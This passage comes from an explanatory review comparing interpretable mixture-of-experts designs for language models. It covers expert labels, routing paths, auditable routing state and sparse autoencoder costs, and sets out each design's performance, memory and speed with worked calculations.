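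To support the conclusion with a second measure, they grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the words each expert promoted with the average for its layer. In the late layers, experts looked far more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10. However, merging clusters can only hide differences between two distributions, so finer clusters will usually give any expert a higher score. A biology expert that favours some biological terms over others would show the same pattern.

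A test on new sentences is more convincing. Herbst and colleagues had a language model write 20 examples for each of 30 OLMoE experts, using only the expert's label. For an expert labeled as helping to complete idioms, an example might be "the elephant in the room", with "room" as the word the expert should promote. In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the right word. Since OLMoE activates only eight experts per token, this mainly shows that the router chose the expert where the label predicted, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was inactive 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected by chance.

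The labels therefore have some predictive value, but they are based only on the text that activates an expert most strongly. OLMoE's router sends an average expert about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens in the sample, while the expert's label is based on 20 short sequences. In one failure that Herbst and colleagues discuss, 11 of the 20 examples for an OLMoE expert contained "i.e.", so the label described the expert as completing abbreviations. The expert also completed "answers" and "jungle" from their first letters, and continued file paths and web addresses. The label identified only 30% of the expert's other examples.

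### Meaning in sequences of experts

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) rely mainly on earlier work for the view that individual experts are polysemantic. They look for meaning in expert paths, the sequences of top-ranked experts that tokens visit over several layers.

They first separated the information that affects routing from the information that cannot. A standard router multiplies a token's vector h by a matrix R to get one score per expert. The scores depend only on the part of h that lies in the space spanned by the rows of R. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span this space, then

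$$h_{\text{visible}} = VV^\top h, \qquad h_{\text{blind}} = h - h_{\text{visible}}, \qquad R\,h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

Suppose two experts have the router vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and the token is (3, 1, 5). The experts score 4 and 2. The part of the token visible to the router is (3, 1, 0), and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 changes neither score, although the chosen expert still receives the whole vector. In OLMoE, which has 64 experts and a width of 2,048, the visible part has at most 64 dimensions.

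Ye and colleagues split each token's vector into a part the router can read (the visible part) and a part it can't (the blind part) in six mixture-of-experts models. The visible part predicted the top expert in the current layer about 99% of the time, but in the next layer only about 35% of the time. The blind part predicted the next layer's expert 65 to 75% of the time. They infer that each layer sorts tokens by a different property and that experts prepare the information the next router will use. Some of the blind part's advantage in predicting the next layer may come from its size, since in OLMoE it has about 31 times as many dimensions as the visible part.

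If each layer sorts tokens differently, a path through the layers can be much more specific than any expert on it. For example, one expert might handle food and law, and an expert in the next layer might handle food and sport. Both are polysemantic, but a token routed to both is probably about food.

Ye and colleagues looked for such paths by running about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They then grouped tokens routed to the same top experts in layers 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish for fat. In a separate test on Qwen3, colons took different paths in clock times, before lists and in Python code.

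These groups are impressive, but a path is a very fine unit. With 32 experts per layer, nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths, or more than three million for every token in the sample. Tokens that agree on all nine choices must be similar in many ways. Ye and colleagues say the groups they show are representative of thousands of others, but don't report what share of tokens falls into such groups. They also leave out of their paths three of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b uses on each token.

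Their numerical test suggests that interpretability is not unique to the routing signal. They grouped tokens into 32 clusters per layer using the visible part, the blind part or the whole vector, then combined the cluster choices across the nine layers as if they were experts. In all three cases, at least 95% of the groups passed an automated check for interpretability. Samples of ten tokens had an average of 4.3 distinct tokens in the visible groups, 1.1 in the blind groups and 1.4 in the whole-vector groups. The blind groups mostly contained repeats of one token, while the visible groups combined different words with similar roles. It would help to know whether a random part of the vector with only 32 dimensions would do the same.

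Ye and colleagues do not compare mixtures with dense models or measure prediction, so they hold neither parameters nor compute equal. We also can't tell from their results whether a special design would produce clearer paths.

### How far the findings conflict

The claims about neurons and paths are compatible, because an expert can be polysemantic even if each of its neurons is monosemantic. An expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons. One could respond only to semicolons, another only to chemical suffixes, and hundreds more could each respond to a different unrelated concept.

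In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) explain why training might assign unrelated concepts to the same expert. Concepts that seldom occur together, such as herbs and computer code, rarely interfere with each other, so a router can safely send both to one expert. Closely related concepts would interfere more often. Separating related concepts therefore keeps individual neurons easier to interpret, but it may make the expert's overall role harder to describe.

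Herbst and colleagues think a short label can usually describe a whole expert, while Ye and colleagues think the expert is the wrong unit to interpret. But the two papers test different things. Herbst and colleagues' labels describe where an expert contributes most, whereas a path in Ye and colleagues' work includes every token for which the expert ranks first. Herbst and colleagues also say they do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

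Lasy and colleagues used the same labelling method but tested the labels over a wider range of text, checking whether each label predicted if the router would choose the expert at all. The labels averaged an F1 of 0.305 on OLMoE and 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero.

These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones above 0.8, because only 15% of the new examples were positive, compared with half of the earlier ones. A scorer that correctly classifies 80% of positives and 80% of negatives has an F1 of 0.80 on a balanced set but 0.55 on this one. Always answering yes would score 0.67 on the balanced set and 0.26 on this one. The new scorer also applied a stricter standard. Even so, on OLMoE the labels scored only slightly better than always answering yes, so they are poor guides to an expert's full range of inputs.

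Lasy and colleagues also measured that range. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted its selection and sorted their descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. A perfectly coherent expert would have all 20 features in one cluster, though that is a demanding standard, since a legal expert might need separate features for courts, patents and citations. Random features would fall into about 16.6 clusters. The average was 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, both closer to random than to perfectly coherent. One expert covered both C preprocessor commands and herbs and spices.

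An expert could still apply one operation to many kinds of input. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens by meaning or by the processing they need. Grouping by processing would preserve some of the case for task specialists. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove that tokens with similar vectors must get similar router scores, but they also found in five models that tokens with very different vectors could get similar scores. The second result is a reason to doubt that all groupings have a simple explanation.

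On balance, the evidence supports Ye and colleagues' view of individual experts, while the evidence for cleaner neurons is positive but probably exaggerated. Monet therefore has more room to improve on ordinary mixtures than MoE-X does. It is designed to make experts readable, which they mostly aren't in ordinary mixtures, whereas MoE-X is designed to make neurons readable, and an ordinary mixture may already have many readable neurons.

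### The measured cost of auditable routing

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, offer a more modest kind of interpretability and measure its cost against a closely matched standard mixture. Each router in their design reads an extra vector of 128 numbers that the experts never see. After each layer, the model adds an update to this vector. Apart from limits on its size, the vector at layer L is the sum of all earlier updates Δs_ℓ, so its effect on the router's preference for expert a over expert b splits exactly by layer:

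$$(w_a - w_b)^\top s_L = \sum_{\ell<L} (w_a - w_b)^\top \Delta s_\ell$$

Here w_a and w_b are the router's weights for the two experts. If three earlier updates contribute 1.5, −0.4 and 0.2, they add up to 1.3 in favour of expert a, and a researcher can see that the first update contributed the most. The formula still holds with the limits in place, because the model records each change after applying them.

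Javat and Kazakov tested the design in mixture-of-experts models upcycled from two small dense models, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-270M. The baseline also had 16 routed experts, two of them active, and was trained on the same number of tokens, about 30 billion. The new design added less than 1% to active parameters, total parameters and computation per token. They trained each version three times.

| Model family | Change in perplexity (95% interval) | Change in average benchmark score (95% interval) |
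|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | +0.19% (+0.12 to +0.25) | −0.05 points (−0.14 to +0.04) |
| Gemma | −0.06% (−0.45 to +0.32) | −0.16 points (−1.66 to +1.35) |

The increase for SmolLM2 corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.002, far smaller than the average difference of 0.033 between the small versions of MoE-X and Switch. The Gemma benchmark result is inconclusive by Javat and Kazakov's standard, which allowed a drop of at most one point.

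The routers relied on the extra vector. Removing its contribution changed the chosen pair of experts in 88% of decisions in the SmolLM2 models and 70% in the Gemma models. But the router also uses the token's ordinary representation, which the record doesn't cover. The record can show which earlier layer influenced a choice, but not what the chosen expert does or whether it handles a single concept. Javat and Kazakov also found that an existing attribution method recovers related influences from ordinary mixture-of-experts models without changing the architecture.

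## The results side by side

The papers on these designs use different baselines and units. The table below gives the main result for each design at its largest size, with a second row where a paper also tested a standard mixture of experts. An empty cell means the paper reports no figure or did not run the test.

| Design | Largest language model | Training tokens | Baseline | Held equal | Not held equal | Result against baseline | Interpretability measured on the same model |
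|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEER | | | Dense | Training compute | Total parameters | Loss 0.107 lower | |
| PEER | | | Mixture of 128 experts | Training compute | Total parameters, routing rule | Loss 0.040 lower | |
| Multilinear mixture | 124M | | Dense | Total and active parameters, training steps | Running time | Loss 0.010 higher (tensor ring) or 0.017 higher (CP) | Examples only |
| Mixture of Decoders | One layer of a 3B model | 0.48B | Transcoder | Parameters of the replacement layer, training text | Computation per token | Loss lower, shown only in charts | Concept detection and steering |
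| Monet-VD | 4.1B | 100B | Dense, 3.8B | Training text, and roughly total parameters and compute | 8% more parameters in Monet | Accuracy 0.9 points lower (zero-shot), 1.7 lower (five-shot) | Examples only; removal tests at 1.4B |
| MoE-X | 1.76B (555M active) | 32.8B | GPT-2 Medium, 354M | Training text | Active and total parameters, training compute | Loss 0.151 lower | Detection test on one layer |
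| MoE-X | 1.76B (555M active) | 32.8B | Switch | Active parameters, training text, and nearly total parameters | Possibly the starting weights | Loss 0.043 lower | Detection test on one layer |

PEER has no entry for size or training tokens because an isoFLOP comparison varies both while holding compute fixed, and the PEER paper shows the best model sizes only on a plot. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* gives the number of training steps for its GPT-2 models (100,000) but not the number of tokens.

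### Perplexities as differences in loss

The natural logarithm of a ratio of perplexities gives the difference in loss, in nats. For PEER at the larger compute budget, the differences from the dense model and from the mixture of 128 experts are

$$\ln\frac{18.31}{16.45} = 0.107, \qquad \ln\frac{17.12}{16.45} = 0.040$$

both in PEER's favour. For MoE-X on OpenWebText, the differences from Switch at the small and medium sizes are

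$$\ln\frac{19.42}{18.36} = 0.056, \qquad \ln\frac{14.78}{15.43} = -0.043$$

so MoE-X was worse at the small size and better at the medium one. The multilinear models need no conversion, since their results are already losses.

Differences in loss can be converted into differences in training compute. In He's experiments, the dense model's loss fell by 0.264 nats when the training budget rose from 6×10^18 to 2×10^19 FLOPs. At the smaller budget, PEER's loss was 0.145 nats lower than the dense model's, or 55% of that drop. If loss falls steadily with the logarithm of compute, a dense model would have needed (20/6)^0.55, or about 1.9, times as much training compute to match PEER. At the larger budget, PEER's lead was 0.107 nats, and the same rate gives a factor of 1.6. For the mixture of 128 experts, the factors are 1.6 at the smaller budget and 1.4 at the larger. These factors are rough because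 the rate is estimated from only two points, but PEER's advantage was equivalent to somewhat less than a doubling of the training budget, before counting memory or running time.

### Dense-equivalent size

Accuracy can't be converted into nats. A common scale that covers both is the size of the dense model that would score the same. If dense models of sizes n₁ and n₂ score s₁ and s₂, a model that scores s between them has a dense-equivalent size of

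$$n = n_1 \left(\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)^{(s - s_1)/(s_2 - s_1)}$$

which assumes that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of size. With no examples in the prompt, Park and colleagues' dense models averaged 0.484 at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.520 at 3.8 billion. Monet-VD 4.1B averaged 0.511, which is three-quarters of the way up:

$$1.3 \times \left(\frac{3.8}{1.3}\right)^{0.75} \approx 2.9 \text{ billion}$$

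This figure is very rough, since a half-point change in Monet's average would lower it to 2.5 billion or raise it to 3.4 billion. The five-shot scores give 2.6 billion. Individual zero-shot benchmarks give figures from 2.1 billion on WinoGrande to more than 3.8 billion on SIQA and OpenBookQA, where Monet-VD beat the largest dense model. The horizontal version does worse. Monet-HD 1.4B had a zero-shot average of 0.463, the same as the dense 770M model.

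The same method works for MoE-X and Switch, with the losses of GPT-2 Small and Medium as the two dense points, and for the smaller PEER model that Berges and colleagues trained, with the question-answering scores of their dense models. The multilinear GPT-2 has only one dense baseline, so its estimate below uses the rate at which loss fell between Yang and colleagues' two GPT-2 models on OpenWebText. Ranges show how an estimate varies across tests.

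| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Dense-equivalent size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEER on a 134M base | about 134M | 1.04B | 325–360M |
| Switch Small | 180M | about 520M | 180–280M |
| MoE-X Small | 180M | about 520M | 150–225M |
| Multilinear GPT-2 | 124M | 124M | 116–120M |
| Monet-VD 1.4B | about 1.4B | 1.465B | 1.1B |
| Monet-VD 4.1B | about 4.1B | 4.1B | 2.6–2.9B |
| Monet-HD 4.1B | about 4.1B | 4.1B | 1.9–2.3B |

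PEER performed as well as a dense model with more than twice its active parameters but only about a third of its total. MoE-X Small matched a dense model with roughly its active parameter count, which is well under half of its total. Monet-VD matched one with about two-thirds to three-quarters of either count. The multilinear model lost only a few percent, though its result comes from a single run of a small model.

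For Monet, a loss of one point of accuracy and a loss of a quarter of the parameters describe the same result. The first sounds much smaller because benchmark averages rise slowly with size. Park and colleagues' largest dense model had almost three times as many parameters as the middle one but scored only 3.6 points higher. The training text was also fixed at 100 billion tokens, and a large dense model might have gained more from its extra parameters with a longer run.

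### What inserting a sparse autoencoder costs

Sparse autoencoders are the usual alternative to building interpretability into a model. Two of the papers measured how much performance a trained model loses when its activations are replaced with an autoencoder's reconstructions. Park and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders. They tried autoencoders for the outputs of the feedforward layers and others for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 Small.

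| Model and test | Original model | With autoencoder | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, average of eight benchmarks, feedforward outputs | 0.571 | 0.473 | −9.8 points |
| Gemma 2 2B, average of eight benchmarks, residual stream | 0.571 | 0.337 | −23.4 points |
| GPT-2 Small, perplexity on OpenWebText | 22.83 | 31.60 | +0.325 nats |
| GPT-2 Small, perplexity on Lambada | 32.71 | 38.21 | +0.155 nats |
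| GPT-2 Small, perplexity on WikiText-103 | 49.89 | 55.33 | +0.103 nats |
| GPT-2 Small, perplexity on WikiText-2 | 44.36 | 49.16 | +0.103 nats |

These losses are much larger than those of the interpretable designs. Gemma lost about 39% of its accuracy above guessing in the first case and 92% in the second, while Monet-VD lost 4 to 7% relative to its dense baseline. GPT-2's loss rose by 0.325 on OpenWebText, more than the 0.284 difference between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. Over the same four test sets, the autoencoder raised loss by an average of 0.172, while MoE-X Small's loss was an average of 0.033 higher than Switch's.

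The number of layers replaced matters a great deal because the errors accumulate. For GPT-2, Yang and colleagues name only one location, the output of the eighth of 12 layers, so the rise in perplexity probably comes from a single autoencoder. They don't say how many of its features could be active at once. Allowing more active features would make the reconstruction more accurate, so a different setting could have given a much smaller rise.

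Park and colleagues say they used the available autoencoders with 65,000 features for Gemma, which leaves unclear how many of the model's 26 layers they replaced. The results suggest they replaced many. With residual-stream autoencoders, the model scored within six points of guessing on all eight benchmarks, which would be surprisingly bad for one autoencoder of normal quality. Their domain-removal test also suggests this. Inserting autoencoders with 262,000 features in that test lowered accuracy on MMLU questions by an average of 3.9 points per domain, while the feedforward autoencoders in the benchmark comparison lowered MMLU by 10.7 points. The loss in accuracy depends on which autoencoders a researcher inserts and how many, so neither figure applies to the method in general.

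A good objection to this whole comparison is that an autoencoder used only for analysis doesn't reduce the deployed model's performance, because researchers can run it beside the model on a copy of the activations. The performance drop in the comparison therefore measures how much of the information the model relies on is missing from the autoencoder's features.

Even changing the model's behaviour through an autoencoder need not incur the full loss. Let x be the original activation vector, x̂ the autoencoder's reconstruction, and x̂′ the reconstruction after a researcher has switched off some features. Instead of passing on x̂′, the researcher can pass on

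$$x' = x + (\hat{x}' - \hat{x})$$

If no feature changes, x′ equals x and the model behaves exactly as before. But whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays in x′, possibly including some of the knowledge the researcher wanted to remove.

Someone choosing between the two approaches is therefore choosing between a somewhat weaker model and a less complete explanation. Yang and colleagues argue that MoE-X comes out ahead because its explanation is perfectly faithful, while their chess autoencoder recovered only about 96% of the model's performance. But MoE-X's neurons are perfectly faithful only because they are parts of the model, and the same is true of the polysemantic neurons in GPT-2. Faithfulness is useful only if the neurons are also easy to interpret. On that measure, adding an autoencoder with 4,096 features to a small dense chess model gave a coverage of 0.45, slightly above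 the 0.428 of MoE-X in the main chess comparison. (In a separate comparison at equal total parameters, they report that MoE-X did better.)

Autoencoders also suit developers who already have a model. The Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Gemma 2 2B itself, whereas Monet has to be trained from scratch. Analysis with autoencoders adds little computation unless a developer wants to monitor every token in deployment. Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304, so computing 65,536 features takes 151 million multiplications per layer, or 3.9 billion over 26 layers. The model has about 2.6 billion parameters, so full monitoring would more than double the computation per token. A model with interpretable experts would produce the same kind of signal just by running.

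### Memory and speed

The designs differ far more in memory than in accuracy. The next table shows how they would compare if each replaced the feedforward layer of a model with a width of 2,048 and used the number of experts from its own paper. The figures are calculated from the layers' dimensions, at two bytes per weight. Monet's figures include a quarter of a router because four layers share one.

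| Layer | Weights stored | Memory | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8,192 neurons | 34M | 67 MB | 34M |
| Multilinear, 256 experts | 34M | 68 MB | 34M |
| Monet, 262,144 experts | 38M | 76 MB | 38M |
| MoE-X or Switch, 8 experts, 2 active | 268M | 537 MB | 67M |
| Mixture of Decoders, 57,330 experts | 268M | 537 MB | 151M |
| PEER, 1,048,576 experts, 128 active | 4,295M | 8.6 GB | 0.5M plus the search |

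The amount of computation in PEER's search depends on the length of its queries, which the PEER paper does not give. With eight heads and queries of 128 numbers, the search would add about 3 million multiplications, and PEER would need by far the least computation of any layer here. If the queries were as long as the model's width, the search would add about 50 million, and PEER would need more computation than the dense layer.

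In a model with 24 layers, PEER's experts would fill 206 GB, more than two 80 GB processors can hold. Monet's would fit in under 2 GB. Park and colleagues also list less computation for Monet's router than for PEER's, because Monet doesn't choose among the k² candidate pairings. Their formula overstates this saving because it counts a full inner product for each candidate, when PEER's router only adds two half-scores it has already computed.

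The number of multiplications predicts running time poorly, and timings exist for only two of the designs. Wong and colleagues' PEER model took about 20 times as long to train as a standard mixture, which would far more than cancel a saving of nearly half the training compute. The multilinear layers were about 100 times slower than a linear layer on a single input. Yang and colleagues don't report running times or memory use for MoE-X, but it should run at about the same speed as Switch, since both multiply tokens by two large blocks of weights. The zeros that ReLU produces inside those blocks would save no time without special code.

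PEER can be memory-intensive as well as slow. The sample code in He's paper makes a separate copy of every retrieved expert's weights for every token. At a width of 1,024, with 128 active experts, it copies 262,144 numbers per token. The paper's training batches contained 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, so running the code exactly as written would produce 69 billion numbers per batch, or 137 GB. The million experts themselves take up 4.3 GB. A specialised routine can avoid the copies by using each vector as soon as it is read. Copies like these are why He treats active parameters as the main constraint on memory.

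### How the matching rule shapes the result

The difference in performance between a design and a dense model combines what a standard mixture gains over the dense model, mainly by storing more weights, with what the design gains or loses against the standard mixture. Three of the comparisons allow these two parts to be measured separately in nats, where a negative number means a lower loss.

| Comparison | Standard mixture against dense | Design against standard mixture | Design against dense |
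|---|---|---|---|
| PEER on C4, larger budget | −0.067 | −0.040 | −0.107 |
| MoE-X Small on OpenWebText | −0.218 | +0.056 | −0.162 |
| MoE-X Medium on OpenWebText | −0.108 | −0.043 | −0.151 |

If a comparison holds only training compute equal, as PEER's does, the designer can add weights that few tokens use, and both parts can then be gains. But PEER stores more weights than the mixture in all but the widest models, so its second part also includes the benefit of those extra weights.

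MoE-X Small performed worse than Switch but still beat GPT-2, because the benefit of extra weights and computation outweighed that deficit. The comparison with Switch is fairer, and whether MoE-X does better or worse than Switch depends on model size.

Monet and the multilinear mixture have about as many weights as the dense layer and restrict how the layer can use them. With no added weights to make up for these restrictions, a small loss is to be expected. Judging by OLMoE's zero-shot scores, added weights could raise accuracy by about 1.8 points, three times the 0.6 points by which Monet-VD 1.4B fell below its dense baseline.

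The explanation doesn't fit every result. In vision, the multilinear MLP-Mixer beat its dense baseline by about a point with the same number of parameters, so a restriction can sometimes help. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* trained these models for 300 passes over the same photographs, and sharing factors may have helped by reducing overfitting. Overfitting is much less of a concern for a language model trained on most of its text only once or a few times.

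Comparing a design only with a dense baseline can also overstate how much its own changes improve interpretability. In Yang and colleagues' chess experiment, Switch achieved about 94% of MoE-X's gain in coverage over the dense GELU model, which fits the finding in *The Expert Strikes Back* that single neurons in standard mixtures often detect a concept well. Switch achieved only about 54% of the gain in reconstruction, so MoE-X's own changes account for nearly half of that gain, unless Switch lacked the dense starting weights that MoE-X had.
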